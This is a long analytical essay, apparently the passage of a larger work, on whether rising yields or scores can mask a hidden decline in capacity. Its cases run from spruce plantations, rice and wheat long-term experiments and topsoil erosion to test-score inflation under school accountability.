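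A better climate and more nitrogen could mask a decline in the soil. If poorer soil had cut growth by 20 percent while these changes raised it by 37.5 percent, growth would still have risen by 10 percent (0.8 × 1.375 = 1.10), as it did on the spruce plots. The calculation shows only that the record is compatible with hidden damage. Beech gained more than spruce, as one would expect if spruce had harmed its own soil, but the two species may instead respond differently to warmth. Separating the effects would require comparing spruce with a mixed forest on similar soil over the same period.

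Volume is also an imperfect measure of wood. *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2018) found that the wood of spruce, pine, beech and oak on the old plots had become significantly less dense. The weight of wood has therefore increased less than its volume.

### Foresters who objected at the time

Yield tables did not include the state of the soil, but many foresters were thinking about it. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, notes that by the 1880s foresters were warning of disease and impoverished soil in German monocultures. A movement for "biological" forest management emerged within the profession in those years. Its members argued that their colleagues endangered future harvests by paying too much attention to calculation and too little to soil and differences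 between sites.

Jönsson's main example is Henrik Hesselman, a Swedish forest scientist who wanted the highest possible yields and helped create a national inventory of Sweden's timber. In the 1920s Hesselman argued for mixing beech into conifer forests as a kind of fertilizer, and called pure conifer stands on old beech land "abominations". Yet he recommended clearcutting in northern Sweden, because he believed sunlight on the bare ground would release nitrogen there. Jönsson uses him to criticize histories, Scott's among them, that equate rational forestry with uniform plantations, since a forester who counted trees could oppose monoculture because he wanted more timber.

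The warnings came before the main evidence of decline, so the soil explanation is not just hindsight. They also make it harder to tell whether owners overlooked the damage or accepted it as a trade-off for earlier profits. Scott reports that foresters first saw spruce as a way to restore worn-out forests, but that profits from the first rotation were so large that few made any effort to return to mixed woodland. An owner who had read the critics might still have chosen spruce. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a sum due in 80 years is worth about 9 percent of its face value today. If prices stay the same, a 2.6 percent gain in the first harvest would then make up for losing a quarter of every later one, though the owner's descendants, who had no say in the decision, might have judged it differently.

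Knowledge of the problem changed practice in some places, as the beech circles in Saxony show. Swedish foresters also regarded mixed forests as a reasonable option, but Swedish forestry came to strongly favor monocultures after the Second World War, when machines made uniform stands cheaper to work and fertilizer offered another way to maintain soil fertility. Uekoetter (2011), in *The Magic of One*, describes a similar shift in German farming, where monoculture spread despite the doubts of farmers, advisers and scientists.

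### A decline that foresters measured and reversed

Radiata pine in South Australia is a clearer test of whether a timber plantation can degrade its own site. Reports from the early 1960s described poor growth where foresters had felled a first crop and planted a second. By the end of the decade, it was clear that second crops across the state were producing about 30 percent less than first crops, a loss equal to the worst figure in Plochmann's range.

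The alarm led to experiments that identified the cause much more firmly than anyone had in Saxony. Crews had been burning the branches and other debris left after felling, or pushing them into long rows, so much of the organic matter never returned to the soil. Grass and other weeds then invaded and competed with the young trees. When foresters kept the debris on the site, disturbed the ground less and controlled the weeds, the second crop grew far better. Evans reports that these and other changes had eliminated the decline by 1990, and according to FAO the second and third crops now grow substantially better than the first.

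The supporting condition here was organic matter on the ground, which routine timber production was destroying. Restoring it brought the growth back, a kind of demonstration the German case lacks. The foresters still planted only pine, so a shortage of species had not caused the decline, and Scott's emphasis on diversity would have led them toward a more expensive remedy than they needed.

The recovery doesn't prove that the soil is as good as it was originally, because the later crops came partly from genetically better trees. FAO raises the same problem with eucalyptus plantations in Brazil and the Congo, where growers keep replacing old varieties with more productive ones and rising yields could hide a deteriorating site.

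Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that soil and handling matter more than monoculture itself. Evans began measuring pine plots in Swaziland in 1968 because of the Australian reports. The trees grow for only 15 to 17 years before felling, so he could follow three crops within one career. The forest was a monoculture and the plots received no fertilizer, but crews left the debris where it fell. On the granite soils that cover most of the forest, FAO later reported that the third crop had 11 percent more volume than the second, although some of the trees were probably genetically better. On a smaller area of phosphate-poor soil, the second crop was worse than the first, but the third was no worse than the second. In Chinese fir plantations, where workers often remove or burn nearly all the debris after felling, studies report a drop of about 10 percent in the second crop and a further drop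 of up to 40 percent in the third.

### The spruce losses since 2018

The other half of Scott's argument is that uniform stands are more vulnerable to storms and pests. Growth records can't settle this, because Pretzsch and colleagues left out plots that storms or bark beetles had damaged. Their results describe how fast spruce grows in undamaged stands.

A great deal of Germany's planted spruce died from 2018 onward. A severe storm in January of that year left fallen timber in which bark beetles could breed, and three unusually dry years followed. The beetles tunnel under the bark and cut off the tree's supply of sugars. A healthy spruce can often drown them in resin, but a tree short of water produces less, and warm summers let the beetles raise more generations. Insect damage accounted for about 43 million of the 80 million cubic metres of timber felled in Germany in 2020, according to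 the Federal Statistical Office.

As a result, spruce fell from about 25 percent of Germany's forest area in 2012 to about 21 percent in 2022, behind pine, according to the national forest inventory. Growth per hectare across all species was about 16 percent lower than in the previous inventory period. The acceleration in growth on the experimental plots up to 2000 therefore cannot be extrapolated to later years. Pretzsch and colleagues had noted in 2014 that the droughts of 1976 and 2003 were short and that longer droughts might reduce growth for much longer.

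Although these losses look like a delayed failure, they could have happened without the forests gradually becoming more vulnerable. An 80-year-old spruce stand on dry lowland soil may have been just as vulnerable in 1990 as in 2018, but had not yet gone through three such summers in a row. It would then have grown well for so long because the weather was milder.

Separate shares of the damage for drought, beetles and the way foresters planted the trees would not add up, because each factor makes the others worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that drought and beetles kill 10 percent of the trees in a district's pure spruce stands. They would have killed 2 percent if the stands had been mixed, and the pure stands would have lost 1 percent without the drought. Avoiding the drought would then have prevented nine-tenths of the loss, and planting mixed stands would have prevented eight-tenths.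 A forester who blames monoculture and a climatologist who blames the drought can therefore both be right.

Drought best explains the timing, since the plantations had stood for decades without losses on this scale. Beetles killed most of the trees, but drought and fallen timber made the outbreak possible. Spruce suffered so heavily partly because foresters had planted much of it in dense, single-species blocks on warm, low ground outside its natural range. This combines two choices, where to plant spruce and whether to plant other species with it. Beetles have also killed large areas of mountain forest in the Bavarian Forest National Park, where spruce dominates naturally, and old beech trees died in the same dry years on sites where beech is native.

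## Replacing lost capacity with purchased inputs: intensive cropping

A farmer harvests every year and so should notice failing soil much sooner than a forester, who may wait decades to see whether a second crop grows as well as the first. But the farmer can also buy replacements for much of what the soil used to provide. Organic matter holds water, keeps the ground loose enough for roots, and releases nutrients as soil organisms break it down. Fertilizer can replace the nutrients, and irrigation can replace the stored water. Pesticides hold back diseases that build up when a field grows only one crop, and a better variety produces more grain on the same land. Yield per hectare, the usual measure of cropland performance, combines all these contributions, so it can hold steady while the soil's share shrinks.

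### How fertilizer can hide a loss of nitrogen

Suppose a rice crop must take up 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare to yield 6 tonnes, and it takes up half of the fertilizer nitrogen the farmer spreads. If the soil supplies 70 kilograms, the farmer needs to spread 60 kilograms of fertilizer nitrogen. If the soil later supplies only 45, the farmer needs 110 to harvest the same 6 tonnes, and only the fertilizer bill changes.

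Grain per kilogram of fertilizer, which agronomists call partial factor productivity, falls from 100 to 55 in this example. Such a fall is a useful warning but not proof of damage. The ratio would also fall, to 75, if a farmer wanted 7 tonnes from the undamaged soil, which would take about 93 kilograms of fertilizer.

Extra production hours in the factory model take time away from upkeep, but fertilizer doesn't. Using more of it need not speed up the soil's decline, so the arrangement could in principle last forever.

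A fall in the soil's nitrogen supply can be hard to see. Most soil nitrogen is bound up in organic matter, where roots can't use it until microbes break that matter down. Cassman, Olk and Dobermann, in *Scientific evidence of yield and productivity declines in irrigated rice systems*, describe what seems to go wrong in fields that stay under water for most of the year. Microbes there have little oxygen, and compounds called phenols build up in the organic matter. Phenols are known to slow the release of nitrogen from crop residues, and they may do the same in the soil's own organic matter.

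On one research farm in the Philippines, soil under three flooded rice crops a year held more than twice as much organic carbon as soil under unflooded rice. It also held two and a half times as much phenol per kilogram of carbon. Organic matter can therefore accumulate while the nitrogen supply falls. Someone tracking organic matter, the obvious measure, would have concluded that the soil was improving.

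### The rice experiment at Los Baños

That farm belongs to the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which released the first modern high-yielding rice variety in 1966. Since 1968 its staff have grown three rice crops a year on the same one-hectare field at Los Baños, giving some plots no nitrogen fertilizer and others one of three rates. They removed the straw after each harvest and kept switching to the best available varieties. Dobermann, Dawe and colleagues (2000), in *Reversal of Rice Yield Decline in a Long-Term Continuous Cropping Experiment*, give these figures for annual production, in tonnes of grain per hectare:

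| Years | No nitrogen fertilizer | Highest nitrogen rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–72 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| 1978–82 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| 1986–90 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| 1992 and 1995 | 11.0 | 19.2 | 8.2 |

Production on the most heavily fertilized plots fell by almost a third in about eighteen years, under what agronomists considered the best management. The decline was visible because the staff kept fertilizer rates nearly constant until 1991. A commercial farmer whose yields were slipping would probably have applied more fertilizer, and the decline might not have appeared in the district's statistics.

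From 1992 the staff did much the same. They raised the top dry-season rate from 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare to about 200, and applied it in three or four doses instead of two, timed to the plant's growth. They also began routine spraying against a fungal disease and, a year later, against stem borers. The best dry-season yield in 1993 was 9.4 tonnes, close to the 9.7 and 9.9 tonnes of 1970 and 1971.

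Part of this recovery came from favorable weather. Dobermann and colleagues used crop models to break down a dry-season gain of 2.25 tonnes compared with 1989–91. They attribute 1.20 tonnes to more sunshine, 0.37 to the extra fertilizer and 0.68 to other changes in management, mainly better timing of the fertilizer. They add that 1989–91 had unusually little sunshine, so the share attributed to sunshine may be too high.

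The unfertilized plots didn't recover in the dry season. A comparison of the table's two columns shows that nitrogen fertilizer accounted for 23 percent of production on the best plots in 1968–72 and 43 percent in 1992 and 1995. This is a rough measure of dependence on fertilizer, because plots that have gone decades without it may have poorer soil than their neighbors. But Dobermann and colleagues say that if the soil's nitrogen supply had declined, the new regime addressed the outcome and not the cause.

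Unplanned breaks in cropping gave the best clue to the cause. Repairs to the irrigation system in 1991 and 1993, and a seed shortage in 1994, left the field without a crop for about two months, and the soil partly or fully dried out. Unfertilized rice planted afterward yielded 5.3 tonnes, compared with 4.0 in years without the break, and took up about 15 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare. That nitrogen had evidently already been in the soil, in a form the plants couldn't use. The benefit was gone by the next dry season, and skipping a crop lowered the year's total by about 4 tonnes, so a manager who wanted the most grain each year would not have chosen to skip one.

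Soil from the period of steepest decline would help settle the matter, but the staff did not archive samples until after 1983. *Long-term soil carbon accumulation and nutrient depletion under intensive chemical fertilization* (Nishigaki, Arai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed soil from 1985 to 2019 and found that total carbon and nitrogen had risen steadily while available nitrogen had fallen in every treatment. The available share of total nitrogen had halved by 2019. *Is intensive rice farming exhausting our soils*, Concepcion's article for IRRI's magazine, puts the loss of nitrogen-supplying capacity at 21 to 29 percent and quotes the researchers as saying that fertilizer is "effectively masking the underlying decline in indigenous soil fertility".

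By contrast, Pampolino, Laureles and colleagues (2008), in *Soil carbon and nitrogen changes in long-term continuous lowland rice cropping*, sampled four long-running Philippine experiments and found that soils with balanced fertilizer had kept their capacity to release nitrogen over 15 years. The newer record is at least a decade longer, which might explain the difference if the loss is slow, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the decline as settled.

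Warmer nights may also have contributed to the early fall in yields. A machine-learning analysis described in IRRI's *AI unlocks secrets of rice yield sustainability after 50 years* (2025) identifies them as a critical factor in the losses of the 1970s and 1980s, alongside the reduced nitrogen supply. Warmer nights probably don't explain the whole decline, because Ladha, Radanielson and colleagues (2021), in *Steady agronomic and genetic interventions are essential for sustaining productivity*, found that yields before 1991 still fell in all three seasons when night temperature, sunshine, variety, sowing date and fertilizer were held constant.

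The same analysis shows that the recovery took a lot of work to maintain. Annual production had no significant trend from 1996 to 2017, but over the experiment's fifty years the staff planted 72 varieties, and after 2000 they changed the water depth, seedling handling and pest control as new problems appeared. Some of this work compensated for less sunshine and warmer nights, which were lowering the yield that even a perfectly managed crop could reach. In the late wet season, fertilized yields still kept falling by about 48 kilograms per hectare a year, probably because of diseases and insects.

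### How common such declines are

Los Baños is an extreme case, because few farmers grow three flooded crops every year without a break. In *How widespread are yield declines in long-term rice experiments in Asia?* (2000), David Dawe and colleagues looked at other sites. According to Dobermann and colleagues' summary, declines appear to be less common where farmers grow two rice crops a year and harvest 4 to 7 tonnes from each, a system that covers about 14 million hectares in Asia.

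Yields usually plateau where farmers alternate rice with wheat. *How extensive are yield declines in long-term rice-wheat experiments in Asia?* covers 33 experiments in South Asia and China. With the recommended fertilizer, rice yields stagnated in 72 percent of them and wheat yields in 85 percent. As on the eucalyptus plantations, better varieties may be hiding a decline in the soil.

### Wheat on the same field since 1843

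The world's longest-running field experiment is more reassuring. In 1843 John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert sowed wheat on Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted in southern England, to find out how much grain such land could yield, for how long, and which constituents of the soil would run out first. Some strips have received farmyard manure every year, others have received various fertilizer mixtures, and one has received nothing. Poulton, Johnston and colleagues review the results in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*. Like other old experiments, Broadbalk has no randomized or replicated treatments, but the strips are large and the differences between them are enormous.

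The strip without fertilizer or manure still yields about 1 tonne per hectare. Elsewhere on the field, the best yields have risen from about 3 tonnes in the early years to more than 13 now, according to Rothamsted Research's *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment* (2024). Manure has more than doubled the organic matter in the soil, but Down To Earth's *Breaking new ground* gives nearly the same average yield for 1950 to 2019 with manure (4.8 tonnes) as with fertilizer (4.9 tonnes). On this soil, fertilizer seems to have made up for any yield benefit of the additional organic matter.

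The fertilizer has not been masking a decline in the soil either. Organic matter has stayed roughly constant on the unfertilized land and is slightly higher on the fertilized strips, probably because bigger crops leave more roots and stubble behind. From 1996 to 2017, staff tested how much nitrogen the soil itself could supply by growing oats without nitrogen fertilizer on part of each strip. The oats took up 22 to 25 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare on land that had received none since 1852, and about 44 kilograms more on the strip that normally received the most fertilizer, although some of that may have been fertilizer left over from earlier years.

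Broadbalk is seriously limited as evidence about erosion because it started late. A 1623 map shows the field as plowed land, and it may have been farmed for much longer, so most of the original organic matter had probably gone before Lawes and Gilbert took their first sample. In the United States, cropping has removed as much as 30 to 50 percent of the soil's original organic carbon, according to *Future roots for future soils*. The Morrow Plots at the University of Illinois, which have grown maize since 1876 on former prairie, recorded more of the decline. Even there, yields on worn-out ground rose sharply after 1955, when staff began applying lime and fertilizer to part of it.

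Fertilizer has not replaced all the benefits of crop rotation on Broadbalk either. In recent years, wheat grown after a two-year break has yielded over 3 tonnes per hectare more than wheat grown continuously, mainly because the break reduces pests and diseases that live in the soil. Continuous wheat also tends to need more nitrogen to reach its maximum yield, which is lower.

### Topsoil in the US Corn Belt

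Plots on level ground also miss erosion, the physical removal of soil. Thaler, Larsen and Yu (2021), in *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt*, used satellite images to find places in Midwestern fields where the dark, carbon-rich upper layer had disappeared. They related these places to the shape of the land, then used elevation data to extend the estimate to 390,000 square kilometres. They estimated that 35 ± 11 percent of the cultivated area had lost the layer. The losses were worst on rounded hilltops, which suggests that plowing is an important cause, because each pass drags some soil downhill.

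They estimate that the missing topsoil lowers crop yields by about 6 percent and costs $2.8 billion a year. If the 6 percent is an average for the whole region, the loss on the stripped land must be about 17 percent. This loss doesn't appear in any farmer's records, because it is the difference between the actual harvest and what the same field would have yielded with its topsoil. Breeding and fertilizer have raised American maize yields several times over since the 1930s, so a farmer on a hilltop that has lost its topsoil may still harvest far more than any earlier owner did.

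Later work suggests the loss is large compared with natural rates. Larsen and colleagues estimate that the Midwest has lost 57.6 billion metric tons of soil in 160 years, according to Science News' *More than 57 billion tons of soil have eroded*. Measurements at 14 native prairies put the typical erosion rate before farming at 0.04 millimetres a year. The US Department of Agriculture assumes these places can tolerate 1 millimetre a year, 25 times as much, and its estimates of actual erosion leave out soil moved by tillage.

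It is less clear that the pursuit of yield caused the damage. Farmers plowed these hills from the start, when yields were low, and a farmer with no interest in record yields would have plowed them too. A computer forecast for the Midwest suggests that farmers could avoid about 95 percent of the next century's soil movement if they all adopted low-intensity tillage, which disturbs the ground much less. The loss therefore comes mostly from plowing rather than from intensive cropping as such.

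### One weakness in most of the crop: the 1970 maize blight

Uniform seed creates a risk that doesn't lower yields until a disease arrives. To produce hybrid maize, seed companies cross two lines and must stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. They used to hire crews to pull off the tassels by hand. In the 1950s and 1960s, most of them switched to plants with Texas cytoplasm, which prevents a plant from making working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits it from its mother, so hybrids that differed in most of their genes still shared the same cytoplasm. By 1970, about 85 percent of US maize carried it.

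That summer a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north from the southern states. The strain makes a toxin that especially damages plants with Texas cytoplasm. The country lost about 15 percent of its maize, worth roughly $1 billion, and the average yield fell from 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72. In 1971 the yield rose to 88. Companies had gone back to ordinary cytoplasm and hand detasseling as fast as they could multiply the seed, and the weather was less favorable to the fungus.

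As with uniform spruce before the beetles, earlier yields did not reveal the danger, which was that so many fields shared the same weakness. The country lost 15 percent of its crop with 85 percent of it exposed, so the exposed fields lost about 18 percent. If only a fifth of the crop had carried Texas cytoplasm, the same damage per field would have meant a national loss of 3.5 percent, and probably less, since the fungus would have had more trouble spreading.

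The blight fits the definition of erosion only loosely. The soil and the plants were not wearing out, although the national crop had become less diverse as companies cut the cost of making seed. Yields recovered within a year because ordinary cytoplasm still existed and breeders could multiply it in a few months, whereas a farmer whose hilltop is bare has no similar reserve of soil.

### When the replacement can last

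The obvious objection is that yields have risen. *Changes in lowland paddy soil fertility in the Philippines* reports that the country's average rice yield rose from 1.3 tonnes per hectare in 1966 to 4.0 in 2018. Broadbalk's best yields have more than quadrupled. If purchased inputs can support a field for 180 years, it seems unreasonable to say they mask lost capacity. The farmer has replaced one source of nitrogen with another, and an owner who knows this and budgets for it has made a trade-off.

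This objection is right for many farms, but only as long as the inputs remain available, they replace what the soil did, and using them doesn't speed up the loss.

Broadbalk once failed the first condition. Large groups of men used to hoe the weeds by hand, but many farm workers left for the First World War and did not return. Weeds then spread so badly that by the 1920s yields had fallen markedly on every strip, whatever fertilizer it received. The staff had to leave parts of the field unsown in rotation until herbicides offered another way to control the weeds. The crop had needed the labor as much as the nitrogen, which was easy to overlook while labor was plentiful.

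Purchased inputs replace some lost functions but not others. Fertilizer nitrogen works as well as nitrogen from humus, but continuous wheat on Broadbalk still yields less than wheat grown in rotation. On a neighboring barley experiment, Rothamsted Research reports that the highest yields occur only where manure has raised the soil's organic carbon, so fertilizer alone does not fully replace manure there. However, five years of manure raised yields almost as much as 160 years of it, which suggests that this loss would be fairly quick to repair.

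The third condition failed in Germany after the First World War. Chemical plants that had made ammonia for explosives needed a new market, and officials and scientists urged farmers to restore their exhausted soils with ammonium fertilizer. Uekoetter recounts that heavy use made many soils acid, which held back crops. Rye and barley harvests in 1925–27 were 81 percent of those in 1911–13, though wartime exhaustion of the soil was partly to blame. Lime corrects acidity, and Rothamsted has spread chalk on Broadbalk for this purpose as needed since 1954. German farmers, however, found liming slow and expensive.

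Potassium depletion in Philippine rice fields is a current example. Better nitrogen management produces bigger harvests, which remove more potassium from the field. Nishigaki and colleagues found that by 2019 potassium in the high-yielding plots at Los Baños had dropped below the level at which rice becomes deficient, even though irrigation water adds a good deal every year. Cassman and colleagues report that staff at a second Philippine site raised the nitrogen rate by 43 percent in 1992. Yields then rose from about 7.0 to 8.1 tonnes where staff also doubled the potassium, but fell from 6.4 to 5.6 tonnes where they applied none.

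A farmer can check how much the soil still contributes by leaving fertilizer off a small patch and comparing its harvest with the rest of the field, which is equivalent to the stress test in the factory. Cassman and colleagues report that researchers did this on working rice farms in Asia. Within one small area of similar soils, the unfertilized patches yielded from 2 to 6 tonnes per hectare. Standard soil tests did not predict which fields would do well, and the farmers' fertilizer rates were unrelated to what their soil could supply.

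## Moving effort to what is tested: schools judged by scores

Researchers can check a school's results much as they checked those rice fields, by giving pupils a second test in the same subject that nobody has prepared them for and comparing the two scores. Where officials reward or punish schools for their results, pupils have sometimes done much worse on the second test. This is good evidence that the official scores are inflated, but it doesn't show that the pupils have lost anything they will miss later. The evidence on later effects is mixed, though on average it suggests that the pressure did former pupils some good.

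### How a test stands in for a subject

No test can cover a whole subject, so examiners ask about part of it and infer how well pupils know the rest. Suppose third-grade math consists of 500 skills and a test has 40 questions, each on a different skill picked at random. A pupil who has mastered 300 of the skills can expect to answer 24 questions correctly, give or take about 3. The inference works because the pupil is as likely to know a tested skill as an untested one.

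That stops being true once teachers can predict the questions. In the 1990s Texas wrote a new version of its state test every year and published the questions afterward. But Klein, Hamilton and colleagues point out in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) that the versions had very similar question types, wording and graphics.

Suppose, then, that the questions always come from the same 100 skills and that a teacher spends extra time on those. By the day of the test the pupil has mastered 80 of them instead of 60, and can expect 32 correct answers. An outsider would infer that the pupil knows 400 of the 500 skills. The true number depends on what the extra time replaced:

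| What the extra time replaced | Tested skills known (of 100) | Other skills known (of 400) | All skills known (of 500) | Expected score (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 60 | 240 | 300 | 24 |
| Time that taught no math | 80 | 240 | 320 | 32 |
| Some other math | 80 | 220 | 300 | 32 |
| A lot of other math | 80 | 190 | 270 | 32 |

A score of 32 is inflated whatever the teacher gave up, but the pupil ends up knowing less math only if the extra time replaced a lot of other math. A second test drawing on all 500 skills would distinguish the three cases, with expected scores of about 26, 24 and 22. Those differences are too small to see in one pupil's result but would show in an average over several hundred pupils.

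The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal testing program with no consequences for schools, comes fairly close to such a test. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions for the grade, so the full set can cover much more of the subject than one pupil could get through in the time allowed. Trained administrators, rather than the pupils' own teachers, give the test.

### Where the time comes from

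The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, required American states to test pupils every year from third to eighth grade and to judge schools by the results. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) describes what 349 school districts said about their timetables five years later:

| Subject or period | Districts reporting a change | Average change in those districts (minutes a week) |
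|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | +141 |
| Math | 45% | +89 |
| Social studies | 36% | −76 |
| Science | 28% | −75 |
| Recess | 20% | −50 |
| Art and music | 16% | −57 |
| Physical education | 9% | −40 |

Districts that cut science had been teaching it for 226 minutes a week, so they cut about a third of that time. But these averages exclude districts that reported no cut. If those districts kept their timetables, the average loss across all districts was about 27 minutes a week in social studies and 21 in science. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of the shift might have happened without the law.

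Teaching time can also shift within a subject. Chicago began to judge its schools and pupils by the Iowa Test of Basic Skills in 1996–97. The economist Brian Jacob, who studied the policy, reports in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* that the share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points on questions about computation and number concepts, which make up much of the Iowa math test, but by only 4.3 points on problem-solving. In reading, pupils improved by about 5 points on every type of question, so teachers don't seem to have favored one reading skill over another.

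Schools can also move attention between pupils. Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national average in reading. Extra help for a pupil far above or far below that average is unlikely to change the percentage, so a school under pressure has reason to concentrate on those just below it. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that pupils who had earlier scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates on either side of that range. But the differences between pupils were much smaller than the differences between schools, which suggests that most schools changed their teaching for everyone.

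The share of pupils in special education, whose scores Chicago often left out of its official results, rose from 11.6 to 13.9 percent. Schools also made more pupils repeat a year in grades where the policy did not require it. Science and social studies scores rose more slowly than reading and math scores. Jacob reads these findings as support for Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that strong rewards for one task draw effort away from others.

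Teachers can also respond to pressure by working more. Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz found that pressure from the federal law led untenured teachers in the tested grades to work longer hours than their colleagues. They also found neutral or positive effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their scores in reading, math and science tests that carried no consequences for the school. If the cuts in science lessons had seriously harmed learning, science scores should have been among the first to fall.

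### Tests that nobody had prepared for

Researchers call a second test of this kind an audit test. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports an early and unusually careful audit in a large, poor urban district. Until 1986 the district judged its schools by a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C. It then switched to a similar test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

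The district reported scores in grade equivalents, which express a result as a school year and month. A score of 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, and 4.3 is six months ahead of that. The median school's math results were:

| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year as the official test | 3.7 |
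| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year as the official test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, four years after the district dropped it | 3.8 |

The publisher had set the national averages for Test B seven years later than those for Test C, and Test B's averages were harder to reach. With updated averages for Test C, the last score falls from 3.8 to 3.7, about six months below the official result. One school scored more than three years lower on the old test than on the new one.

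To check whether pupils had simply not tried on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel version of Test B, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Their scores differed from the official results by at most one month. Practice on the official test may have made up for some loss of effort, but a general lack of interest is unlikely to explain a six-month gap. The similar scores also suggest that teachers had taught pupils to handle the kind of question Test B used, and had not just drilled the exact questions.

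Third-graders scored 3.7 on Test B in 1987, when it was new to the district, and 3.7 on Test C in 1990, when it had become unfamiliar again. If the two tests are comparable, pupils knew about as much math in 1990 as in 1987, even though the official score had risen by six months. This resembles the case in which the pupil swaps some math for other math and ends up knowing the same amount. The comparison is rough because some teachers may already have been preparing pupils for Test B in its first year.

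Reading results were less clear. The median school's official score rose by only one month between 1987 and 1990, and in 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the new one. This is at least consistent with the math results, since reading scores had hardly risen and there was little inflation to detect.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critical article, argues that the evidence linking high stakes to inflated scores is thin, and objects that neither the district nor its tests are named. The objection is fair, since nobody outside the project can repeat the work, but the project could get access only by keeping the names secret. One district withdrew a few weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

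Texas pupils took both the state test and NAEP, so anyone could compare their gains on the two. Klein and colleagues did this using standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. A gain of 0.4 would lift an average pupil to about the 66th percentile of the earlier group. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, and scores were also rising in the rest of the country.

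The two tests also showed different trends in the score gap between white and black pupils, which narrowed a good deal on the state test and widened slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. Teachers in low-scoring schools reported more test preparation, which could explain the difference. The state test may also have been too easy to show further gains by the strongest pupils. Klein and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

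Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state math test tended to do well on a math test with open-ended questions, with a correlation of 0.46. For school averages the correlation was 0.02, so a school's average on the state test was almost no help in predicting its average on the other. School averages on two of the other tests, one in math and one in science, had a correlation of 0.78. With only 20 schools, the true school-level correlation between the state test and the open-ended test could plausibly be as high as 0.45, and Klein and colleagues warn that the schools were not representative of Texas.

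Some of the Texas gains were real. In fourth-grade math, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that another RAND team had celebrated the state's NAEP results only months before. The two reports addressed different questions, and both can be right if Texas pupils improved but state test scores overstated the improvement.

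In Chicago, scores on the Iowa test rose sharply once they carried consequences. By 2000, math scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends and the mix of pupils would have predicted, and reading scores were about 0.2 higher. Other large Midwestern cities had no such rise. On a separate state test, which carried no penalties, Chicago had been catching up with other Illinois cities since before the consequences began, and in third and sixth grade it continued to do so at much the same pace afterward.

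Jacob concluded in 2002 that most of the gain on the Iowa test came from skills specific to that test and from greater effort. For example, pupils improved most on reading questions near the end, as if they had learned to keep going. In a later summary he is more cautious, noting that the two tests covered somewhat different material and that pupils may have stopped trying on the state test when it ceased to matter. He also argues that a gain can be worth having even if it doesn't carry over to another test, as when a child learns to add fractions.

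None of these audits shows the delayed failure that would indicate erosion. In the urban district, the official score dropped by half a year when the test changed, but the drop removed existing inflation. Results on the unfamiliar or unrewarded tests were roughly level in that district and rose in Texas and Chicago. However, an audit of the same age group might not detect erosion, because third-graders could do as well as ever on third-grade math and still be less ready for algebra.

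### Calculus grades and the courses that follow

To find out whether good results now come at the expense of later ones, researchers need to follow the same students over time, ideally students who did not choose their teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 such students at the US Air Force Academy from 2000 to 2007. The academy assigns students to instructors at random. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams, and the instructors divide the marking by question, so a lenient instructor can't raise one class's grades relative to another's. Students must then take further math and engineering courses whether or not they enjoyed the first one.

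The choice of instructor had a small effect on results in both calculus and the later courses. In each case, an instructor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.6 percent of the final mark in calculus.

Instructors' success in raising calculus grades did not predict how their students did afterward. The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that instructors who excel at raising current achievement harm their students' later achievement, but the estimated negative relationship is too weak to distinguish statistically from zero.

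The results by rank and experience are stronger. The lecturers were mostly younger officers with master's degrees. Students of associate and full professors did worse in calculus than the lecturers' students but better in the later courses. Both differences were about 0.7 of a standard deviation in instructors' effectiveness, or less than half a percent of a student's mark. Students gave higher ratings to instructors who raised current grades and lower ratings to those who improved later results. The calculus instructor who ranked last for later results came sixth in the student ratings.

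Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. Every instructor sees the exam in advance, and junior instructors may stick more closely to its content while experienced professors teach more broadly. Students might also pick up different study habits from different instructors.

This harm is delayed, and a dean who looked only at calculus grades would miss it. It would not eventually lower those grades, because it appears in other instructors' courses. Students of the junior instructors gained less for later courses than they would have under a senior professor, but they did not forget any math.

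Gains from good schoolteaching also often fade. Carrell and West cite estimates that only 20 to 50 percent of a teacher's effect on test scores lasts into the following year. When a gain fades, the pupil returns to where they would otherwise have been. Teaching to the test counts as erosion only if it leaves the pupil below that point.

### What happened to the pupils as adults

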